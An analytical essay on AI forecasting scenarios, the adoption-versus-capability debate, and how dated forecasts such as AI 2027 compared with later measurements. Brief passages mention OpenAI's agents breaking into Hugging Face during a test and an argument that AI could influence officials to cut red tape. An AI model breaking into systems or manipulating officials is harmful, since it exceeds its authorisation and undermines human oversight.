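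Readers who want to know what will actually happen have to estimate the chance of a deliberate slowdown themselves. One of the project's forecasters gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI progress. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that companies or governments would delay it past that date. If that chance is the same however fast AI is improving, the reader's estimate is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. But a slowdown is probably more likely in the futures where AI improves fastest, because those cause alarm. If the chance of delay is 50% in the futures where the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive by January 2030, the estimate drops to 30%.

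A scenario set can make the same distinction by separating how fast AI could advance from how fast people let it.

| | Companies go as fast as they can | Companies or governments hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress is technically possible | AI automates research by about 2030 | AI looks slow but could speed up within months |
| Fast progress isn't technically possible | AI looks slow until someone finds a better method | AI looks slow, and holding back makes little difference |

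AI progress looks slow in three of the four cells, but merging them into a single "slow progress" branch would hide differences that should affect what a government does. Suppose a government considers closing its AI testing team in 2030 because the technology has barely improved for two years. If companies have run out of ideas, closing the team may do little harm. If companies have agreed to wait, the government needs the team to check that they are keeping to the agreement and to be ready if it breaks down.

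Restraint is harder to represent in a matrix than in a set that branches on pace first. GO-Science's six axes already allow 64 combinations of extreme outcomes, and a seventh for restraint would make 128. In a branching set, the writers could add a single fork to the fast trajectory, where restraint matters most. They would then need to decide what triggers the restraint, who takes part and how long it lasts, as the AI Futures Project did with OpenBrain's vote.

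GO-Science leaves UK government action out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them. This is sensible for most departments, and GO-Science cautioned in 2023 against overstating any single government's influence. The US government has much more power over the leading companies, so a scenario set that left out its actions would miss one of the main influences on pace.

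Whether companies *can* hold back depends on another axis, the number of competitors. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Two companies lead in Transformation Economy, so a joint pause might need only their agreement and some way of checking it. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete, and GO-Science estimates that even today an open model matches the best closed one after about three months. If only the makers of closed models paused, and open models could keep improving without newer closed models to learn from, the pause would hold back the most advanced AI for about three months.

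## What changes if adoption, not capability, sets the pace?

A three-month delay matters to companies racing to build the best AI, but GO-Science calls it "almost nothing" for adoption across society. Firms and public services can take years to work out how to use a new technology, so the date a capability first appears may be a poor guide to when most people will feel its effects. Scenario writers who accept this would pay more attention to diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use.

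The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that adoption sets the pace in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

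### Why each stage has its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (new AI methods) from innovation (the products that companies build with them). Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use grows, sometimes with changes to organisations, laws and social norms. In the programming example from Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the large language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Extreme personalisation of software comes only at the last stage, after people have adapted to the technology.

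Products that have to learn from the real world can improve only as fast as they gather experience there. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed people at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies had to improve them by driving in realistic conditions and couldn't safely expand that driving quickly. Other products need knowledge that organisations have never written down.

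Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a US health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

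Diffusion also depends on people reorganising their work. According to the economic historian Paul David, electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Productivity rose when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. A better AI model doesn't reorganise a firm's work, and the slowest part of a job may have nothing to do with AI. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

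*Existential and/or Normal Technology* links Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book on competition between countries, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy than from inventing them first. In his account, the United States overtook Britain largely because it trained many mechanical engineers, who carried new manufacturing methods from one industry to another. A scenario based on his work would compare countries by how many of their people can put AI to use, as well as by how good their best models are. Slow Burn comes close, because in it China catches up with the US through large-scale deployment and industrial capacity.

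### Speed of adoption against usefulness

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it.

If this 25% gain eventually applied to 40% of all working hours, output per hour would rise by 10%. The extra growth each year would depend on how long AI takes to spread that far.

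| Eventual gain in output per hour | Years to reach it | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 40 | 0.24% |
| 20%, because AI is twice as useful | 40 | 0.46% |

Doubling AI's usefulness adds about 0.2 percentage points a year, while speeding up adoption adds well over 1.5. The example assumes that usefulness and adoption speed are independent. If firms adopt better AI sooner, as GO-Science generally assumes, then capability progress also moves a scenario from the second row towards the first.

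### The UK's five adoption speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor don't write scenarios. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect 2027 to look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think social effects depend on choices that people and institutions haven't made yet. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* was strikingly accurate about the technology, but he has conceded that most of its predictions about society didn't even get the direction right.

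Planners still need something to test policies against. GO-Science includes diffusion in its scenarios by comparing AI's spread with that of earlier technologies.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Pace of adoption | Firms using AI | UK growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Electrification in the early 20th century | A small proportion | Modest uplift |
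| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | The internet in the early 21st century | A sizeable minority | Considerable uplift |
| Augmented Growth | Match people at most knowledge tasks | Smartphones in the 2010s | About half | Boom |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Faster than any precedent | The majority | Reduced |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Faster than any precedent | Most | Rapid, with gains pooling at the top |

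The first two scenarios have the same level of AI capability, but the one with faster adoption has more growth. The next two also share a capability level, but the one with faster adoption, Transformation Economy, does worse because displaced workers spend less and some of the profits go to AI companies overseas. So faster adoption can help or hurt an economy, depending partly on whether firms use AI to assist workers or to replace them.

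Analogies with past technologies are easy to grasp, but they leave the dates vague. If the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 matches the opening of Edison's power station in 1882, then 2030 corresponds to 1890, and the productivity gains arrive around 2062. GO-Science's analogy is to the early twentieth century, when electrification was much further along. GO-Science could remove the ambiguity by giving a number for each scenario, such as how many years AI adoption takes to rise from 10% to 50% of firms.

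The UK set has no scenario that combines highly capable AI with slow adoption, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to that. In such a scenario, AI in the 2030s might diagnose most illnesses as well as a doctor while hospitals are still replacing old record systems and regulators are still approving tools one at a time.

GO-Science states the assumptions behind its scenarios with high adoption and displacement. Using AI for a job has to become much cheaper than employing a person, and firms that adopt early have to outcompete slower ones, with some accepting legal risks to do so. The scenarios also assume that staff change how they work and that neither regulation nor a public backlash blocks the change. Scenario writers could vary these conditions, for example by making AI cheap in two scenarios but having insurers refuse to cover its mistakes in one of them.

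### What the research loop doesn't need

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, argues that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful ones. Hospitals may spend years considering a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

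Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are a poor guide to how people use AI. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to AI, from diffusion, which requires people to use it.

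They are less convincing when they say that ChatGPT's overall growth slowed sharply once it had attracted curious early users. GO-Science reports that weekly users rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. But most of these people could be using it for only a few minutes a week, so the two sides can disagree about how fast the same product is spreading.

The AI Futures Project's more important argument is that AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can put a new model to work as soon as it is ready. The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model therefore doesn't depend on changes at hospitals or law firms. The project also argues that the resulting AI could overcome obstacles outside the companies, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

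It also questions whether learning from the real world has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so two decades can't be a fixed limit. If AI learned as efficiently from each example, it would need much less real-world testing. However, teenagers have spent 16 or more years learning how objects and people move before their first lesson, and even quick learners have to pass a test.

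Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving AI's technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside it. They don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, but they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

The research loop could let capability advance quickly while most of the economy lags behind, but that doesn't mean the economy would then catch up quickly. The loop also depends partly on adoption, because companies have to pay for computing power with money from customers, or from investors who expect customers later.

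Whether adoption or capability matters more depends on the outcome a scenario explores. Jobs and growth depend heavily on how many firms use AI and what they use it for. Some security risks can arise with hardly any adoption. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could misuse them. A finance ministry could reasonably start its scenarios from adoption, while a cybersecurity agency started from capability.

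### What both sides signed

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk magazine. It followed a two-day workshop where several participants tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near term.

Both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top human experts. Until then, when AI automates part of a job or of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up, but not dramatically. They agree that AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that in 2029 it may still fail at mundane tasks such as booking a flight. They expect early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still employed to do most things.

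The AI 2027 writers and Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology. The AI 2027 writers expect it to emerge from AI companies' research, and three of them gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can build it in a laboratory alone, because it will need a feedback loop with the real world, which limits how fast it can be developed. They would consider their own view to have failed if a company developed and deployed it within a decade.

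The two views would therefore be hard to separate in a scenario set that ends in 2029. Writers could use one shared storyline up to the point where AI automates most AI research, then split it. In one branch, AI companies keep accelerating by themselves. In the other, progress slows to the speed at which hospitals, factories and courts provide new experience for AI to learn from.

The two sides also recommend some of the same policies, including independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Both want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion". A ministry could adopt these measures without deciding which side is right about speed.

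### What firms have done so far

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, on an unchanged survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, and a curve of that kind fitted to the same two figures reaches 50% by about the end of 2029. Both dates are close to GO-Science's smartphone scenario, although two readings are very little to fit a curve to.

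Counting firms exaggerates how far AI has spread, because a company with one user counts as much as one that has reorganised around AI. GO-Science reports that around a quarter of UK firms use AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. Adoption is much higher in large businesses than in small ones.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits how factories adopted electricity, with owners buying the equipment years before they redesigned their factories. But a one-year lag would also fit a much faster transition, and the managers surveyed may not know how much of their profit comes from AI.

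According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The first two figures could both be correct. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast without changing the rest. The whole job then takes about 77% as long, so developers can release 30% more software. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. Users' limited time for new software may be a further limit, which would help explain why downloads stayed flat.

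The AI Futures Project also expects bottlenecks like this one until AI can do the other steps, so this example isn't evidence against its view. If AI learned to test and approve software too, the 56% limit would disappear.

### Economists who assume the same AI

If adoption matters as much as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, experts should disagree about the economy even when they assume the same AI capabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public.

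Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and gave the probability that each would be closest to reality. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the slow scenario, in which AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, AI in the moderate scenario completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs research laboratories semi-autonomously. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

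The table gives the economists' average probabilities and the forecasts for labour force participation reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Labour force participation, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being closest to reality in 2030 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
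| US labour force participation in 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

In the rapid scenario, economists attributed about half of the fall in labour force participation to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. Their median forecast for annual economic growth was 3.5%, compared with 2.5% when they made no assumption about AI. The May 2026 edition of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts the experts' growth forecast for the same scenario at around 4%. Several economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and others to the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

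Economists' forecasts varied widely even when the scenario fixed the level of AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, their 80% interval for growth ran from 1% to 7% a year by 2050. Over 25 years, growth of 1% a year would make the economy 28% larger, while growth of 7% would make it more than five times as large.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts. The participation figures show how that share could be so small. Weighted by their probabilities, the three medians in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Within the rapid scenario, the 80% interval ran from 45.5% to 61%, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 points if the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped. The variance, which is the standard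 deviation squared, is therefore about 2 between scenarios and 37 within the rapid one. If the other scenarios were just as uncertain, differences between scenarios would make up about 5% of the total variance. If those other scenarios had intervals half as wide, the share would be about 14%.

This supports making adoption and its effects a separate branch in any scenario set about growth or jobs, but the 5.2% probably understates the importance of pace. The scenarios specify AI's abilities only for 2030, so forecasts for 2050 also reflect disagreement about the 20 years of progress after that. The rapid scenario also does not include AI that surpasses everyone at everything. A fourth scenario with superintelligence might have increased the differences between scenarios, especially for respondents who share the AI Futures Project's views.

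### Which observations would separate the views?

More useful evidence would come from places where the two sides expect different results. Better test scores wouldn't settle the argument because both sides expect them, and slow adoption by hospitals and courts wouldn't settle it because the AI Futures Project's loop doesn't depend on adoption there.

| What to measure | Expected if AI is a normal technology | Expected if research feeds on itself |
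|---|---|---|
| Progress inside AI companies as AI does more of their research | Speeds up modestly, as other steps become bottlenecks | Speeds up several times over, without wider adoption |
| Experience AI needs to become reliable at a new job | Years of use in each industry | Less with each generation, eventually no more than a person |
| Time from a new ability to routine use at work | Stays long, even for much better AI | Shrinks as AI helps with its own installation |

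The first row would probably give the earliest answer, but outsiders can't easily observe it. AI companies would have to report how fast their research is improving as well as how much of it AI does, because AI could do nearly all of the research while limited computing power held back the rate of improvement. For the third row, researchers would need to count hours of use and the decisions people leave to AI, since the number of users is a poor measure of either.

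According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan has also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. Such an assistant would show that companies don't have to adapt AI to each kind of work separately. Its absence would be much weaker evidence, because the AI 2027 writers also accept that AI may still be unreliable at everyday tasks in 2029.

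Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular kinds of work. They consider such abilities necessary, but not always sufficient, for large effects. If AI gained such an ability and firms still took ten years to use it, adoption would be setting the pace. If firms used it widely within a year or two, without the long reorganisation that electricity required, scenario writers would have good reason to let capability set the pace again.

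## How do dated scenarios hold up as real progress comes in?

Evidence about adoption takes years to build up, but dated forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked much sooner. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. By November 2026, it had moved its forecast dates later, then earlier again, and had graded its own predictions more than once. The OECD and UK scenario sets have no monthly storyline to check, but AI has already passed the low end of the range they set out.

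### The likeliest year and the median year

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the mode of its writers' forecasts (the likeliest year) and not the median (the year by which the odds reach 50%). In this invented forecast for a milestone, the two fall in different years:

| Year of arrival | Chance of arriving in that period | Chance of arriving by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
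| 2026 | 14% | 17% |
| 2027 | 22% | 39% |
| 2028 | 15% | 54% |
| 2029 | 10% | 64% |
| 2030 | 7% | 71% |
| 2031–2035 | 14% | 85% |
| After 2035 | 15% | 100% |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2028. Someone with this forecast could call their story "2027" and still think there was a 61% chance that the milestone would come later.

The median can also move without any news about AI. If 2026 ends and the milestone hasn't arrived, the forecaster drops the 17% probability assigned to 2025 and 2026 and scales up the remaining probabilities. The chance of arrival becomes 45% by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029. The median has moved from 2028 to 2029, while the mode is still 2027. Journalists could therefore report the same forecast as a year's delay or as no change, depending on whether they cite the median or the mode.

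### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2029 in 2021, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), where "AGI" means the project's TED-AI milestone. The table shows Kokotajlo's medians for each milestone since the team began the scenario.

| Date of forecast | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | AGI |
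|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | – | – | 2027 |
| April 2025 (publication) | – | – | 2028 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | – | End of 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | – |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | – | 2027 | – |

Only dates in the same column are comparable. In the AGI column, Kokotajlo's median was about two and a half years later in January 2026 than at publication. Lifland's was about three and a half years later, having moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

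Most of the shift came from changes to the project's model, not from slow AI progress. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model could put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Changes to other inputs added the remaining year, including about seven months because METR's 80% time horizon rose more slowly than Lifland's inputs had implied.

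Newspaper coverage was simpler. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

The AI Futures Project objected to similar reports in the Guardian, the Independent and other papers. The reports compared the mode of its old forecast with the output of a new model run on Lifland's median inputs. The project's website showed those inputs by default, but several papers attributed the results to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own AGI median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The project accepted some of the blame, because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. A team member says in the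 comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they contacted every publication, and that the one that replied denied its article contained any errors.

The project also made comparisons harder by changing its main milestone. The original milestone, the superhuman coder, required AI as productive as a company with 30 copies of every programmer, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times faster. The new one, the Automated Coder, is less demanding because it only requires that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025 and mid-2032 for the Automated Coder that December. His forecast for the original milestone must have moved by more than the gap between those dates.

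The mistake persisted after the forecasts had changed. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. By then, the AI Futures Project had twice moved its dates earlier, and had subtitled its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

### The update of November 2026

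A larger change followed a METR report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) said they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They noted that METR had attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They estimated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

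This result depends heavily on the overall speed-up, which METR wouldn't be surprised to find anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for the same share of the speed-up at each end of that range, it contributes a factor of between about 1.2 and 2.4. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from better software and half from extra computing power, which AI doesn't yet speed up. A contribution of 1.7 would then mean that AI makes software research 2.4 times as fast, and a contribution of 1.2 would mean about 1.5 times. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's AI gives a software speed-up of 1.5 in early 2026, so at the low end of METR's range the world would be most of a year behind the scenario.

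Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could have helped competitors speed up their own research. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation.

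The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the updates went in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He considered plans bad if they need more time than that, or if they depend on 2027 and have no fallback. This advice is sensible, since the project's forecasts moved later, then earlier, within 12 months.

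### Grading the scenario

The project's method for checking *AI 2027* is to write a detailed course of events, wait, measure how fast reality is moving along it, and adjust the forecast. For example, if a measure takes nine months to reach a level it would have reached in six months in the scenario, reality is moving at about 67% of the scenario's pace.

In February 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. These were some of the results:

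| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. They graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders instead averaged within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%.

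The grade for a single measure could depend on which forecast it was compared with. METR's 80% time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in which the project's original model reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published with the scenario. That curve contained an error.

The grade for research speed-up was low partly because the team had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, one of the writers said in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR hadn't yet published the trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The team's estimate for late 2025 was about what it had previously assumed for the start of the year. The writer thought the grade was arguably too harsh, because the speed-up had grown a lot during 2025.

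In the scenario, takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By July 2026 the project had raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of roughly 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and said that at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the increase since February came from removing some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, on which AI had been surprisingly slow.

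In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a commenter who appears to be one of the graders wrote that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before, and that company valuations, which the team had graded at 44% of the predicted pace, were now about on trend.

The August review found that the scenario's clearest misses were outside the technology. The scenario has China's government pooling the country's AI research in mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The team also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't yet secure their systems against their own AI agents, so they fell short of the security level the scenario gave OpenBrain. The biggest numerical error was in how much attention the public pays to AI. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was also weakest on society.

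The grades have other limits. The team marks its own work, and it counts some predictions that it admits were easy. One reader of the February post asked how it could grade the leading company's advantage without naming the company. The sternest tests were also still to come, because the scenario changes fastest in 2027. The project did publish what the scenario implied for the end of 2026:

| Measure | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Position in autumn 2026 |
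|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Nearly $70 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion |
| Speed of AI software research compared with no AI help | 1.9 times | Disputed |
| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | Too long for METR's test to check |

Both financial figures are for OpenAI, and both are uncertain. The revenue figure comes from Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The valuation is the one OpenAI was seeking from investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026).

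The February post warned that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to say with high confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027. A scenario with a feedback loop looks much like ordinary fast progress until shortly before the loop takes hold.

### Should the title name a year?

Putting a year in a scenario's title also draws attention to it. *AI 2027* reached people who don't usually read AI forecasts, and US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that nearly everyone on the team still saw it as one of the most likely years when they published.

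Many readers took the year in AI 2027's title as a confident prediction, and the text gave them some reason to. It opens by saying that the scenario "represents our best guess", and a few lines later it gives predictive accuracy as the goal. By publication, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI were both later than 2027. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note near the top explaining that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians were somewhat later.

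A title can also mislead people who judge the forecast afterwards. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by January 2028, many will say the writers were wrong, even if their forecast, like the invented one above, gave that outcome better-than-even odds. If it arrives in 2027, the writers will look more certain than they were.

Naming the year was probably worthwhile for a story meant to reach a wide audience, but the story should have included the median forecast from the first day. The "2030" in the titles of the OECD and UK sets is much less risky because it is the year they describe, not the date of a breakthrough.

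### Why the lowest branches age first

In the OECD's Progress Stalls branch, AI's software time horizon is still about four hours in 2030. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, a month before the OECD paper, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's March correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but a full 20% cut would still leave Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes.

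Its margin of error was wide enough that the true figure could still have been below 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour reading in February had a lower bound of 5 hours, which removed most of that doubt.

The other OECD branches were also behind METR's reading for Opus 4.6. Under the rule for Progress Continues, the horizon doesn't reach 12 hours until early 2027, a year after that reading. Progress Accelerates gets there only about a month sooner, because its doubling time has barely begun to shorten by then. The reading could mean that the world was on the fastest branch, but it fits equally well with steady doublings every four months or with one unusually strong model.

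Hobbs and colleagues' four-hour figure for 2030 is almost certainly wrong, since AI companies are very unlikely to lose an ability they already have. That doesn't rule out the whole Progress Stalls scenario, which also includes ratings for robots, social interaction and memory that METR's software tasks can't test. An AI system that finishes a 12-hour programming task half the time could still need detailed prompts and constant checking in a benefits office.

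A stall also remains possible from a higher level of capability. AI could become far better than it was in 2025, then stop improving in 2027 and stay at that level for three years.

Over time, dated scenario sets tend to lose their slow branches before their fast ones, even if the writers placed both equally well. Capability rarely falls, so a measurement in 2026 can rule out a slow branch by showing that AI has already passed the level it allows for 2030. No measurement that year can rule out a fast branch in the same way, because AI could still catch up before the branch's deadline.

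GO-Science dealt with this by replacing its AI Disappoints scenario with Slow Burn. After three years, it kept its list of uncertainties broadly the same but rewrote all the evidence behind them.

The new set may be harder to prove wrong. In its slow trajectory, AI outperforms people at "a minority of cognitive tasks", and GO-Science doesn't list the tasks or say how to count them. That description stays plausible for longer than a figure like "four hours", partly because nobody can show exactly when it stops being true.

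Accurate dates also matter for tracking progress. GO-Science says the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling time of about three months. But the 4-minute figure matches GPT-4, which came out a year earlier. If GO-Science meant that model, the doubling time was nearly five months.

### Telling which branch the world is on

In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed the evidence that would change his mind. He would move his dates earlier if time horizons and other test scores grew faster, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. He would move them later if revenue only doubled. He also wanted reliable figures for coding uplift. Naming the evidence in advance makes it harder to choose figures later that suit the scenario.

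The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) show the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. This rate of about 16 points a year is close to Epoch's estimate of 14 to 15 for the period since 2024. On this measure, the world is on a "progress continues" branch. The index doesn't yet show the doubling of pace that METR reported at Anthropic, but it would reflect faster research only after companies released better models.

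Higher test scores don't necessarily mean AGI will arrive sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had overestimated 2025 test results, but argued that they shouldn't change their views much as a group. Two people can expect the same scores and disagree about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests are weak evidence of how close it is.

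In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of task AI could do for OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published the same detail, so his finding and METR's could both be true, but of different companies. Staff may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the success rate while ability kept rising.

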